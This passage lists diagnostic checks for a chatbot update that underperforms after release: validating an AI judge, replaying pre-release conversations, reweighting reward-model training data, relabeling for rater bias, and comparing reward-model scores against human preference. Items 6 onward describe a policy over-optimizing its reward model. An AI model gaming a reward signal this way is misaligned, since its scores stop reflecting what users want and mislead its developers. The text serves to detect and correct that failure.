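2. If an AI judge compared the answers, have people label 200 of the comparisons at random. A clear difference from the judge means that the test results themselves are wrong.
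3. Replay conversations from before the release with both chatbots. If the new one wins on these but not in live use, users have probably changed what they ask.
4. Train the reward model with and without prompt weights, and compare both versions on new labeled pairs from natural traffic. If weighting or additional everyday pairs clearly improve the predictions, the training data have a sampling problem.
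5. Ask a representative group of users to relabel a few hundred training pairs. The prompts and responses are the same, so a consistent difference in the labels points to rater bias or to the instructions.
6. Have the same raters compare answers from several stages of policy training. If the reward model's scores keep rising while the raters' preference stalls or falls, the policy is over-optimized.

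For the last check, the company can also measure how often the reward model agrees with raters on pairs of answers from the initial policy and on pairs from the trained policy. A drop in agreement supports the diagnosis, but agreement may also drop because the trained policy's answers are closer in quality. The company should therefore check whether raters agree with one another less often on those pairs.

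Rater bias and over-optimization can occur together. In that case, stopping policy training earlier would limit how much the chatbot exaggerates the bias, but the company would need different labels to remove the bias.
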